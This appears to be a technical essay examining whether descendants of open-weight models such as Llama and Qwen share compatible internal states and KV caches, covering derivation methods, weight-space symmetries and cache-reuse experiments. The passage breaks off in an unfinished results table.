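# Open-weight model lineages as de facto shared latent standards across developers

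## Open-weight models, their descendants and their internal states

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and modify. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) explains that to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of "open source", a developer must also describe the training data in sufficient detail. In 2025, for the first time, models without such a description had more downloads than models with one.

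Most developers cannot afford to pretrain a language model, which involves training it to predict the next piece of text across trillions of examples. Instead, they modify a model that another company has released, very often one from Meta's Llama series or Alibaba's Qwen series. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped this practice across the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. One of the smaller family trees it mapped starts at IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations.

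A language model works internally on long lists of numbers. A model built from another's weights may inherit what those numbers mean, as well as the original's skills. If so, systems from companies that have never dealt with each other could use each other's internal states directly, and a widely copied model would act as a common format that nobody set out to create.

### From a sentence to a prediction

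*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 generation. When this model is given the text "The capital of France is", a tokenizer first splits the text into about five tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, in a table. At this stage, the vector for "capital" is the same whether the word refers to a city or to money.

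The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For every token the layer multiplies the current vector by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it (and its own), turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced this design, the transformer, wrote it as

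$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. A mask blocks every token from attending to later ones. Through attention the position of "is" can pick up information from "capital" and "France". The layer's other part, a feed-forward network, processes each position on its own.

Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, so a hidden state is a running sum that includes every layer's output so far. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state of "is" into one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token, and "Paris" should be among the most probable.

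Pretraining, which starts from random weights, determines what the 1,207th of the 4,096 numbers represents. This design doesn't specify it, and the layers only have to use the number consistently.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of communication between language-model agents, describes two phases in running a model, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first new token. During decode, it adds one token at a time, and each new token must attend to everything before it. The mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to later ones, so their keys and values never change as tokens are added. The software therefore keeps these keys and values in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

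The key-value cache is large. Each layer of the Llama 8B model has 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers. Keys and values across 32 layers add up to 65,536 numbers per token, or 128 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so a 10,000-token document takes about 1.3 gigabytes. Each cached key also depends on its token's position in the text, because Llama rotates the key by an angle determined by that position.

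When one agent has worked through a long document and a second agent needs it, the second normally receives text and runs its own prefill. In what Liu calls "latent communication", the sender (the model that produced an internal state) instead passes embeddings, hidden states or a KV cache to the receiver, which builds on them without a full round trip through text. This can save computation and may convey richer content. One token from a 128,000-entry vocabulary conveys at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes up 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. The second figure measures storage, however, and the receiver may be able to use very little of it.

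Direct reuse is the simplest case: the receiver uses the sender's KV cache with no learned translation and no recomputed layers. The receiver's task performance then measures the latent compatibility between the two models.

### How developers make derivatives

A derivative is a model made by changing the weights of an earlier model. Longpre and colleagues gave their annotators much the same rule, which counts models made by further training, quantizing or merging existing weights, but not models that reuse only an architecture or code.

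Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a typical example. *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) reports that Meta pretrained the model on roughly 15 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on example answers and applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning does not require human ratings, however. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1-Zero from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base by sampling 16 answers to each question and scoring them by rule, such as by checking the final number in a mathematics problem. Each update then adjusted the weights to favour answers that scored above their group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports 10,400 such training steps.

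Developers can post-train a model with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, or with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains far fewer. LoRA freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains a small correction $BA$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, then $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000 numbers, less than one percent of the 16.8 million in $W$. The developer can distribute this correction, called a LoRA adapter, as a small separate file or add it permanently to $W$.

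Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction on a large new body of text, usually code or mathematics. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Math from Qwen2.5 this way. Continued pretraining tends to use far more data than post-training. It is also common. Among the most popular models on Hugging Face, Longpre and colleagues attribute 16 percent of downloads to models made by continued pretraining, 21 percent to supervised fine-tuning and 4 percent to quantization.

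Merging and quantization produce new models without further training. Merging combines the weights of several models, most simply by averaging corresponding weights, so the result has more than one parent. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, which shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes to about 4 but introduces small rounding errors.

Distillation belongs in a separate category, although model catalogues often list it with other kinds of derivation. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher, commonly by fine-tuning it on text the teacher generated. The student learns the teacher's behaviour, but its weights derive from its own initial weights.

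### Architecture, family and lineage

DeepSeek, for example, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for two to three passes over 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1. Even if every sample had filled the 32,768-token limit, three passes would total under 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of what Meta used to pretrain the base model. The resulting model has DeepSeek's name and some of R1's reasoning patterns, but its weights descend from Llama's.

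Published descriptions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B disagree about its base and architecture. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, lists the base as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and the architecture as a distilled mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters work on any given token. DeepSeek's table lists the base as plain Llama-3.1-8B, and the mixture of experts is the teacher model, R1. DeepSeek's model card, preserved in Unsloth's re-upload, *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B*, gives the same base as the table and adds that DeepSeek slightly changed the configurations and tokenizers of its distilled models. Meta's Instruct model is a descendant of Llama-3.1-8B, so the disagreement about the base is less serious than the error about architecture, which confuses the teacher with the ancestor.

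A model's architecture is its design, including the number of layers, their width and the kind of attention. Anyone can copy a design without using the original model's weights. For *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), researchers pretrained three "Llama-style" models, the largest with 3.1 billion parameters, without using any of Meta's weights. Google's first Gemma models also follow Llama's design apart from one function in the feed-forward network, according to *Survey and Evaluation of Converging Architecture in LLMs* (2024).

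A model family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3, is one generation of a brand and can include several unrelated sets of weights. Meta's 8B, 70B and 405B models have 32, 80 and 126 layers and hidden states of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 numbers, so a hidden state from one does not fit into another. However, one layer's cache entry has the same shape in all three, because each model has 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head (width divided by the number of attention heads). Software could copy these entries between models without an error, but the result would probably be useless because, as Liu warns, tensors of the same shape can encode incompatible features.

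A lineage is a base model (a specific pretrained checkpoint, or saved set of weights) and every model whose weights descend from it. Two models from the same base are siblings. Laufer and colleagues call such a tree a "family" and measure "genetic" similarity within it by comparing metadata and model cards, so their measure is not evidence about the weights. The "base_model" field on Hugging Face, documented in its *Model Cards*, gives the model the uploader started from, which may itself be a derivative. The field for Unsloth's copy therefore contains DeepSeek's model, whose own base is Llama.

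The table compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with four other models.

| Other model | Same architecture? | Same brand? | Same lineage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | Llama in both names | Yes, a sibling |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | DeepSeek in both names | No, it is the teacher |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Similar design, other dimensions | DeepSeek in both names | No |
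| A new model pretrained to Llama's 8B design | Yes | No | No |

Two models can have the same shape even when an extra stage of training separates them. Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B both have 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, and *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) presents the second as essentially the first with reasoning data added. But DeepSeek's table lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting point, so a large round of mathematical pretraining also lies between the two.

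### A standard that nobody wrote

A formal standard begins with a written specification. For example, the International Organization for Standardization publishes the dimensions of A4 paper, manufacturers follow them, and anyone can check a sheet with a ruler. A de facto standard is a format that many parties have adopted without a standards body specifying it. The QWERTY keyboard became one because typewriter makers copied a successful machine, long before any committee wrote the layout down.

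The internal format of a model lineage would be an extreme kind of de facto standard. A published configuration file gives the number of layers and the width of the vectors, but no document defines what the numbers in those vectors represent, and only the weights specify the format completely. Nobody maintains the format either. Meta released Llama for people to use and adapt, but did not promise that the internal states of derivatives would stay compatible with one another or that its next pretraining run would keep the old format.

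To call lineages shared latent standards is to make three claims, which can fail separately:

1. **Descendants of one base model keep compatible internal states.** Liu treats two copies of a model as identical by construction and two fine-tunes of Llama 3 as close, while Llama 3 and Qwen2 need a trained translator between them. This is a sensible ordering, but it is a classification and measures nothing. Of the eighteen works in the survey, twelve assume the same model at both ends, which leaves much less evidence about siblings than about copies.

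2. **A few base models account for most derivatives.** The count has to go by checkpoint. Qwen's popularity, for example, is spread over many sizes and generations, and two products that both run on "Qwen" may have no ancestor in common.

3. **Systems from separate developers can therefore exchange internal states.** The "therefore" needs a good deal of support. Both companies would have to expose the inside of their models, handle token positions and cache layout in the same way, and accept data that no human can read from a party they may not trust. Liu recommends natural language where agents must work across organisations, and that advice would stand even if every sibling could use every other sibling's cache perfectly.

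## Why descendants of one model keep its internal coordinates

The first claim, that descendants of one base model keep compatible internal states, depends on the fact that later training mostly preserves the order of the numbers inside a neural network. These numbers have no natural order, and each training run that starts from random weights arrives at its own.

Two networks can produce identical outputs even though their hidden vectors are not interchangeable. For some input, network A has the hidden vector (3, 1). Its last layer applies the readout weights (2, −1) and outputs 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so its hidden vector is (1, 3), its readout weights are (−1, 2), and its output is also 5. The outputs match for every other input too, so comparing them cannot distinguish A from B. But if B receives A's hidden vector in place of its own,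 it has the right values in the wrong order and computes −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1.

Now suppose the receiver is a sibling of A, fine-tuned from the same starting weights, with the readout (2.1, −0.9). It computes 5.4 from A's vector. This result is 8 percent away from A's own answer and clearly represents the same quantity.

### How much freedom a transformer has

The swap in the toy example works in any feed-forward layer. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes such a layer as $W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where $\phi$ acts on each number separately. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the hidden units, then

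$$W_2P^{T}\,\phi(PW_1x+Pb_1)+b_2 = W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 .$$

These units stay inside their layer, however, and no other model would ever receive them. The hidden states that run between layers matter more here. Because all layers share one running sum, a change of coordinates has to happen everywhere at once. Let $R$ be a rotation, so that $R^TR=I$. If every hidden state $h$ becomes $Rh$, then each matrix that reads the hidden state must become $W_{\text{read}}R^T$ and each matrix that writes to it must become $RW_{\text{write}}$:

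$$(W_{\text{read}}R^T)(Rh)=W_{\text{read}}h,\qquad Rh+RW_{\text{write}}z=R(h+W_{\text{write}}z).$$

*ARO* (2026), a paper about training algorithms, derives this as an exact symmetry of the whole transformer.

In Llama and Qwen models, RMSNorm limits how hidden states can be rotated without changing the output. Before a layer uses a hidden state, RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't change the size, but the gains belong to particular coordinates. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if the gains are left where they are, the only rotations and reflections that preserve the output exactly are those that reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Developers can use any rotation if they first fold the gains into the neighbouring matrices.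 Even without this step, a model with 4,096 coordinates has $2^{4096}$ equivalent versions from sign flips alone. Sweeney applied random signed reorderings to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and several other models, and rounding error changed their output scores by at most about one part in ten thousand.

The contents of the KV cache are similarly arbitrary. Attention depends on the products of queries and keys, so a developer could multiply all of one head's queries by an invertible matrix $M$ and its keys by $M^{-T}$ without changing any product. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes this symmetry, along with the freedom to reorder whole heads, and notes that position encoding can restrict the choice of $M$. Llama's encoding rotates pairs of numbers in a key, each pair at a different speed, so an $M$ that mixed the pairs would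 no longer cancel. Values have no position encoding, so any invertible matrix can be applied to a head's values, provided the output matrix undoes it.

### Separate runs and continued runs

A run's random start determines which of these equivalent versions it reaches. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model that the research group EleutherAI trained repeatedly with different random seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of one copy. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a state into a short list of active features and then rebuilds the state from that list. In the middle and later layers of the other copies, its reconstructions were less accurate than a constant guess at the average state. After McCann fitted one rotation for each pair of copies at each layer, the same autoencoder recovered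 85 to 99 percent of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

Those recovery figures overstate the match. In a smaller toy model that McCann also tested, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 94 to 98 percent, so a high score mostly shows that the rotated states have the right overall spread. A stricter measure is whether the same features are active on the same tokens. The correlation on that measure rose from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, which is a large improvement but still leaves much unexplained.

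Sweeney ran a harder test, predicting Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden states from Qwen2-1.5B's, token by token. The two models share a brand and a width but were pretrained separately. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is a constant guess, using the first model's coordinates unchanged scored −0.97. The best rotation scored 0.15, and an unrestricted linear map scored 0.47. The Pythia copies differ only in their seeds, but the two Qwen generations differ in much else, so the rotation's weaker result here is unsurprising.

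A derived model starts from its parent's weights, with the order of its units already set, and each training step changes those weights only slightly. To swap two units, training would have to exchange their weights gradually, passing through intermediate settings that perform worse. The network would end up with the same outputs as before, so the training objective doesn't favor the swap. Sweeney points out that no theorem rules out such swaps, but they seem to be rare. Sweeney matched the coordinates of related models by how strongly their values correlate. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-360M and Llama-3.2-1B, every coordinate of the base model matched the same coordinate of the Instruct version.

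A common starting point is not enough, though. McCann also compared two checkpoints of a single Pythia run, one from step 3,000 and the final one from step 143,000. An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint's states at a middle layer reconstructed the other's worse than a constant guess would. The model's internal coordinates were evidently still changing two percent of the way into pretraining. Models that descend from a finished base model are more likely to share coordinates, but this depends on how much their weights change after they diverge.

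Researchers studied this first under the name of linear mode connectivity. Two networks are linearly mode-connected if every weighted average of their weights, all the way from one to the other, works about as well as the two ends. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, credits Frankle and colleagues (2020) and Entezari and colleagues (2022) with establishing it for models fine-tuned from the same initialization. Ainsworth and colleagues then extended it in 2023 to independently trained networks, after reordering their units. Sweeney has a small example with two 10-million-parameter language models trained from different seeds. At the worst point between them the loss rose by 1.68 nats, and after signed reordering by 0.42. (A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss, and each extra nat divides the typical probability of the correct token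 by about 2.7.)

### Small changes add up

Write one of the base model's matrices as $W$ and the derivative's version as $W+\Delta W$. Given a hidden state $h$, the derivative computes

$$(W+\Delta W)h = Wh+\Delta W h .$$

The first term is the base model's result and the second is the discrepancy. In the toy example $\Delta W$ is (0.1, 0.1), and it adds 0.4 to a result of 5. If $\Delta W$ is one percent of the size of $W$ and has no special relation to $h$, the discrepancy is around one percent of the result. With a reordering, by contrast, the difference between B's readout and A's is (−3, 3), which is larger than either readout.

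A language model has dozens of layers, though, and each one passes on the discrepancy it receives and adds some of its own. If layer $l$ adds $\delta_l$ and multiplies the earlier discrepancy by $a_l$, then

$$e_l = a_l\,e_{l-1}+\delta_l .$$

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers. If each layer adds a one percent error and every $a_l$ is 1, the total error is 28 percent at worst, or about 5 percent if the layers' errors point in unrelated directions. If every $a_l$ is 1.1, the worst case is 134 percent, which is larger than the signal. If every $a_l$ is 0.9, the worst case is under 10 percent.

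Wang measured this factor in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B by putting the base model's blocks into the instruct model (a block is one layer with both its parts) and running 100 inputs through the hybrid. The factor lay between 0.7 and 2.2 in the interior of the network, with spikes at the first layer and over the last two to six. Wang concludes that the errors grow at most linearly. The range alone doesn't establish this, because even a constant factor of 1.1 would make errors grow exponentially. The 3B hybrid kept 97 to 99 percent of the instruct model's scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks, but with all 36 blocks replaced it was very nearly the base model. Instruction tuning also hardly changes the larger Qwen models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test and the only multiple-choice benchmark on which Wang compared base and instruct models.

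### Leading singular vectors

The size of $\Delta W$ says nothing about its direction. For that, several groups have used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}.$$

Each part takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The leading singular vectors are those with the largest $\sigma_i$. If a layer's leading singular vectors don't change, it continues to respond most strongly to the same input directions and write to the same output directions.

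*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared weights before and after fine-tuning in 18 public language models and 14 vision models. It matched singular vectors by rank, the first before fine-tuning with the first after it and so on, concentrating on the top 30. The leading vectors stayed closely aligned, though alignment was weaker in deeper layers and for lower-ranked vectors.

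They then tested whether the alignment mattered. In versions of the language model BERT fine-tuned for different classification tasks, they replaced the fine-tuned singular vectors with the pretrained ones but kept the fine-tuned singular values. Performance barely changed, but it clearly dropped when they used random vectors instead. Swapping the top 30 vectors between versions fine-tuned for different tasks also did little harm.

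Descendants kept the coordinates mainly because most updates were small relative to the weights. In some cases the singular vectors stayed stable despite a large update, and Yu and colleagues found that those updates pointed along the existing leading directions. This stability isn't guaranteed. When they fine-tuned a vision model on images with shuffled labels, its singular vectors drifted much faster than with the true labels.

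The language models in that comparison are mostly BERT-type encoders fine-tuned to judge how one sentence relates to another, which is quite different from turning Qwen into a reasoning model. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its official Instruct version and with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Post-training multiplied nearly all the singular values of the weight matrices by one common factor, except in the reasoning model's attention output matrices, where the factor was higher. The singular vectors also rotated, but the left and right vectors of each matrix rotated together, by almost the same amount.

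This partly contradicts Yu and colleagues, since individual singular vectors can move. But a joint rotation hardly changes the layer's behaviour if $Q$ only mixes directions whose singular values are nearly equal, because $UQ\Sigma Q^TV^T$ is then almost the same matrix as $U\Sigma V^T$. Most of the rotation is probably of this kind, given how little ordinary post-training moves the weights as a whole.

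### Kinds of derivation, from mild to severe

**Quantization** usually disturbs the coordinates least, because plain rounding cannot reorder them. Some compression methods do change them. QuaRot, which quantizes, and SliceGPT, which prunes, use the rotation symmetry described above, as Sweeney notes. Before compression, the rotated model has exactly the same outputs as the original, so users may barely notice the change, but related models can no longer use its hidden states unless someone undoes the rotation.

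**LoRA** limits the directions in which fine-tuning can change a weight matrix. A rank-16 correction $BA$ to a matrix with 4,096 inputs leaves that matrix's output unchanged for any input vector $h$ with $Ah=0$, and such vectors span 4,080 of the 4,096 dimensions. LoRA does not limit how strong the correction is in the other 16 dimensions, and later layers receive whatever the correction adds.

Full fine-tuning during post-training changes almost all of a model's weight tensors (separately stored arrays of weights), but only slightly. Wang compared eight base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families with their official instruct versions. Only 2 of 339 tensors were unchanged in Qwen2.5-7B, and none of 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. Wang treated each tensor as a vector and computed the cosine between the two versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average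 across blocks was above 0.99 for all eight pairs. The size of the change relative to the base weights varied more, from 0.006 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 0.156 for Llama-3.2-1B, with Qwen2.5-7B at 0.015 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.045.

A model labeled "instruct" has not necessarily stayed close to its base model. Wang compared generations and found a relative change of 0.61 for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.049 for its successor.

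It is less clear which part of post-training shifts the coordinates. In Wang's data, Mistral's model, which relied mostly on supervised examples, moved least, and the Llama 3.2 models, which made heavier use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, moved most. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from controlled training runs that tracked the internal directions associated with two faults, repetitive text and sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning substantially moved these directions, while reward optimization mostly kept them and changed how much the model used them. The controlled runs are better evidence about the training method, since Wang's models also differ in size, data and maker. However, they cover only the directions tied to two behaviours, a small part of what a KV cache contains.

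Merging siblings adds little disturbance, because the average of $W+\Delta W_1$ and $W+\Delta W_2$ is no farther from $W$ than the farther of the two parents. Sweeney's experiment shows how much merging depends on shared coordinates. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one to sort news articles and one on Yelp reviews. Averaging their weights produced a model that sorted 91 percent of the news articles correctly. Sweeney then applied a signed reordering to one copy's internal coordinates, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. When the two copies were averaged again, accuracy fell to 27 percent. Estimating the reordering from the two models' hidden states and undoing it brought accuracy back to 91 percent.

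**Continued pretraining** moved the Qwen2.5 models that Wang measured much further from their base than instruction tuning did. Qwen2.5-Coder in three sizes and Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 billion parameters had cosines with the base of 0.52 to 0.75, while the instruct version of the 7B model scored 0.9997. These cosines are safer to rely on than Wang's relative distances, which are hard to reconcile because three are between 0.30 and 0.47 but Coder-7B's is 0.83. The distances probably mix two ways of scaling. For a single matrix whose norm is unchanged, a cosine of 0.70 means a distance of 0.77 when divided by the norm of the base matrix, and 0.39 when divided by the sum of both norms.

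Wang also took one block at a time and gradually changed its weights from the derivative's values to the base model's, keeping the rest of the derivative fixed. By the end, a base-model block is processing the derivative's hidden states, so this comes closer to testing compatibility than any cosine similarity does. For four instruct models, the loss rose by at most 0.0062 nats at any block. For Coder-1.5B, it rose by as much as 9.1 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by almost 9,000, and the rise exceeded 0.1 nats at 27 of the 28 blocks. The largest rise for Math-1.5B was 6.5 nats.

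In the same Math model, Sweeney found that 96.2 percent of coordinates still matched the same coordinate in the base model, although the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30. The numbering was mostly preserved, but the values had changed considerably. An autoencoder trained on the base model's states left 30 percent of the variance unexplained in those states and 67 percent in Math's. A new autoencoder trained on Math's states left 33 percent of their variance unexplained.

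The amount and kind of training presumably determine how well a descendant keeps its parent's coordinates. Two variants of the small open model TinyLlama, one further trained on mathematics and code and the other on Chinese, kept every coordinate in place, with average correlations of 0.87 and 0.82. Both exceed the 0.69 Sweeney found between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its parent, even though DeepSeek only fine-tuned that model. The order of severity given here is a tendency, and individual models will be exceptions.

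**Pruning and vocabulary changes** can leave the surviving weights in exactly their old coordinates, but the states no longer line up. If a developer deletes layer 10, the old layer 20 becomes layer 19, and software that transfers a cache by layer number will put it in the wrong layer. Removing key-value heads changes the cache's shape. A new tokenizer may split "capital" into two tokens where the old one used one, which shifts every later position by one. The receiver's operator can fix these problems if they know what was changed, but this is much harder if nobody recorded the changes.

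**Retraining from scratch** on the same architecture is the extreme case. The new model's weight matrices have the same shapes as the original's, but its internal coordinates are different, as the Pythia copies show.

### What weight distance leaves open

Two models can have compatible states even when their weights are far apart. Wang reordered the 8,960 feed-forward units inside one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the cosine between the block's feed-forward weights and the instruct version's fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. The hidden states entering and leaving the block, and the caches, stayed the same to within rounding error, so they remained usable.

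Assuming that similar blocks are interchangeable is the more dangerous mistake. Llama-3.2-1B and its instruct version have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 in every block, but moving the last block's weights to the base model's values raised the loss by up to 2.8 nats. When Wang replaced only the 6 most similar of the 16 blocks, the model's MMLU score dropped from 48.3 to 39.9 percent.

The direction of a weight change matters as much as its length. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) studied small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one of them, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far along certain directions as along ordinary ones before the outputs changed noticeably. Language models may well have similar directions, which would help explain an oddity in Wang's results. Math-1.5B is farther from the base than Coder-1.5B by cosine similarity (0.53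 against 0.70), yet only 10 of its 28 blocks exceeded the 0.1-nat mark, while nearly all of Coder's did.

Most of these measurements also compare a derivative with its base, but two deployed agents are more likely to run two derivatives. If each derivative is 0.045 away from the base, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is, the two can be up to 0.09 apart, or about 0.064 if their changes are unrelated. These distances are still small enough to justify trying direct reuse, but they don't replace measuring the receiver's performance on a task. The last column of the table therefore lists expectations rather than measured results.

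| Kind of derivation | Change to the weights | Inherited coordinates | Outlook for direct reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Small rounding errors | Kept, unless the method rotates the model first | Good |
| LoRA | A correction in a few directions per matrix | Kept | Good if the correction is weak |
| Post-training | Cosine above 0.99 in eight pairs; relative change 0.006 to 0.156 | Kept | Good for most models, with the first and last layers at most risk |
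| Merging of siblings | An average of the parents' changes | Kept | About as good as for the parents |
| Continued pretraining | Cosine 0.52 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5 Coder and Math | Mostly kept in order, but the values can drift far | Doubtful, and dependent on the amount of training |
| Pruning or a new vocabulary | Parts removed, or text split differently | Kept in the surviving parts | Poor until someone realigns layers and positions |
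| Retraining from scratch | Everything | Lost | None without a trained translator |

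## What happens when one descendant reads another's cache

The weight measurements suggest that most siblings should be able to use each other's internal states. The direct test is to give one model another's KV cache and score its answers.

Suppose a prompt consists of a long text $P$ and a question $Q$. The sender $S$ and the receiver $R$ each run prefill on $P$, which produces the caches $C_S$ and $C_R$. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, compare two distributions for the $j$-th token of the receiver's answer, which in this notation are

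$$p_j=p_R(\cdot\mid C_R,Q,y_{<j}),\qquad q_j=p_R(\cdot\mid C_S,Q,y_{<j}),$$

where $y_{<j}$ is the answer so far. The receiver's weights and the question are the same in both, and only the cache differs. Direct reuse can succeed in two senses. The receiver may answer correctly from $C_S$, or it may answer just as it would have from $C_R$. Neither implies the other, and most experiments measure only the first.

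### DroidSpeak and the sensitive layers

Direct reuse is attractive because it is fast. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a 40,000-token input on one A100 graphics processor. Prefill takes 4 seconds, while starting from a finished cache takes 0.08 seconds.

Liu and colleagues tested eight pairs of models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi series, with up to 70 billion parameters. The two models in each pair shared a foundation model. In some pairs one was the foundation model, and in others both were fine-tuned from it. They only used tasks on which the receiver was better than the sender, so every cache came from the weaker model.

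Direct reuse did badly. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, most receivers lost over half their F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Losses on the other five datasets varied. The receivers still scored higher than the senders working alone, so the caches were of some use to them.

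Liu and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible. They took the sender's cache for one layer at a time and let the receiver compute the others normally. On average, only 11 percent of layers lowered the F1 score by more than 10 percent. These layers varied with the pair of models but hardly with the input, so an operator can find them once for each pair and reuse the result.

Recomputing only the sensitive layers works poorly when they are scattered. In one pair they were layers 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27. To compute the keys and values of layer 16, the receiver needs the hidden states that enter layer 16 for every token of the text. It reused the cache for the layers below, so it never computed those states and has to take the sender's. These are slightly wrong for the receiver, and the error spreads through the layers that follow. Recomputing only the seven sensitive layers means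 importing the sender's hidden states three times, at layers 16, 20 and 25. Recomputing the whole block from 16 to 27 requires only the import at layer 16, and it gave a much smaller error in the output even though five of the twelve layers were not sensitive.

The imported states are also bulky. In Llama-3-8B, a token's hidden state is twice the size of one layer's keys and values together.

DroidSpeak, the system that Liu and colleagues built on this, uses 50 HotpotQA examples to find the best block of layers to recompute for each pair of models. The search takes about three hours on one processor for a 32-layer model. Recomputing only that block made prefill 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast as a full prefill, with negligible loss of quality, and the servers handled up to four times as many requests.

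The 11 percent figure overstates how compatible siblings are. If recomputing 11 percent of the layers were enough, prefill would be about nine times as fast, ignoring the time to load the cache. On average, it was only 2.1 times as fast. Liu and colleagues describe one pair that needed 11 layers recomputed to keep the loss within 5 percent. Many layers that the receiver can safely reuse one at a time evidently cause harm when it reuses them all, as one would expect if small errors add up from layer to layer.

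### Siblings and look-alikes

A later benchmark, *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026), found far smaller losses. It tested six pairs of models within the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. In four pairs, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each read caches from its own base model. In the fifth, Qwen3-8B read caches from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a sibling from another company. In the sixth, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 read caches from its "Thinking" sibling.

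The questions came from HotpotQA, Qasper (on scientific papers) and MultiFieldQA (on single long documents), giving 18 combinations of pair and dataset. F1 fell by 0.008 on average, and by 0.035 at worst, when the receiver used its relative's cache instead of its own. The drop was statistically significant in four of the 18 combinations. The only correction was position alignment, which rotates the cached keys to match the text's new place in the prompt.

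The 0.008 loss from direct reuse is small, but it is measured against a baseline that was already weakened. The benchmark imitates a search system that stores documents in blocks. The sender encodes each block alone, as if nothing came before it, and the software joins the caches when a question arrives. The baseline is the receiver using its own separately encoded blocks, which preserve only part of the documents' benefit. That benefit is the receiver's score after reading the full prompt normally minus its score with no documents. With position alignment, the five receivers kept on average 63 percent of it on Qasper, 55 percent on MultiFieldQA and 21 percent on HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B kept 3 percent on HotpotQA, so there was almost no benefit left for a relative's cache to reduce.

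Shi and colleagues also ran a test for Qwen3-8B without this handicap. The sender processed the whole text in order, and the receiver processed only the question.

| Source of the cache | HotpotQA | Qasper |
|---|---|---|
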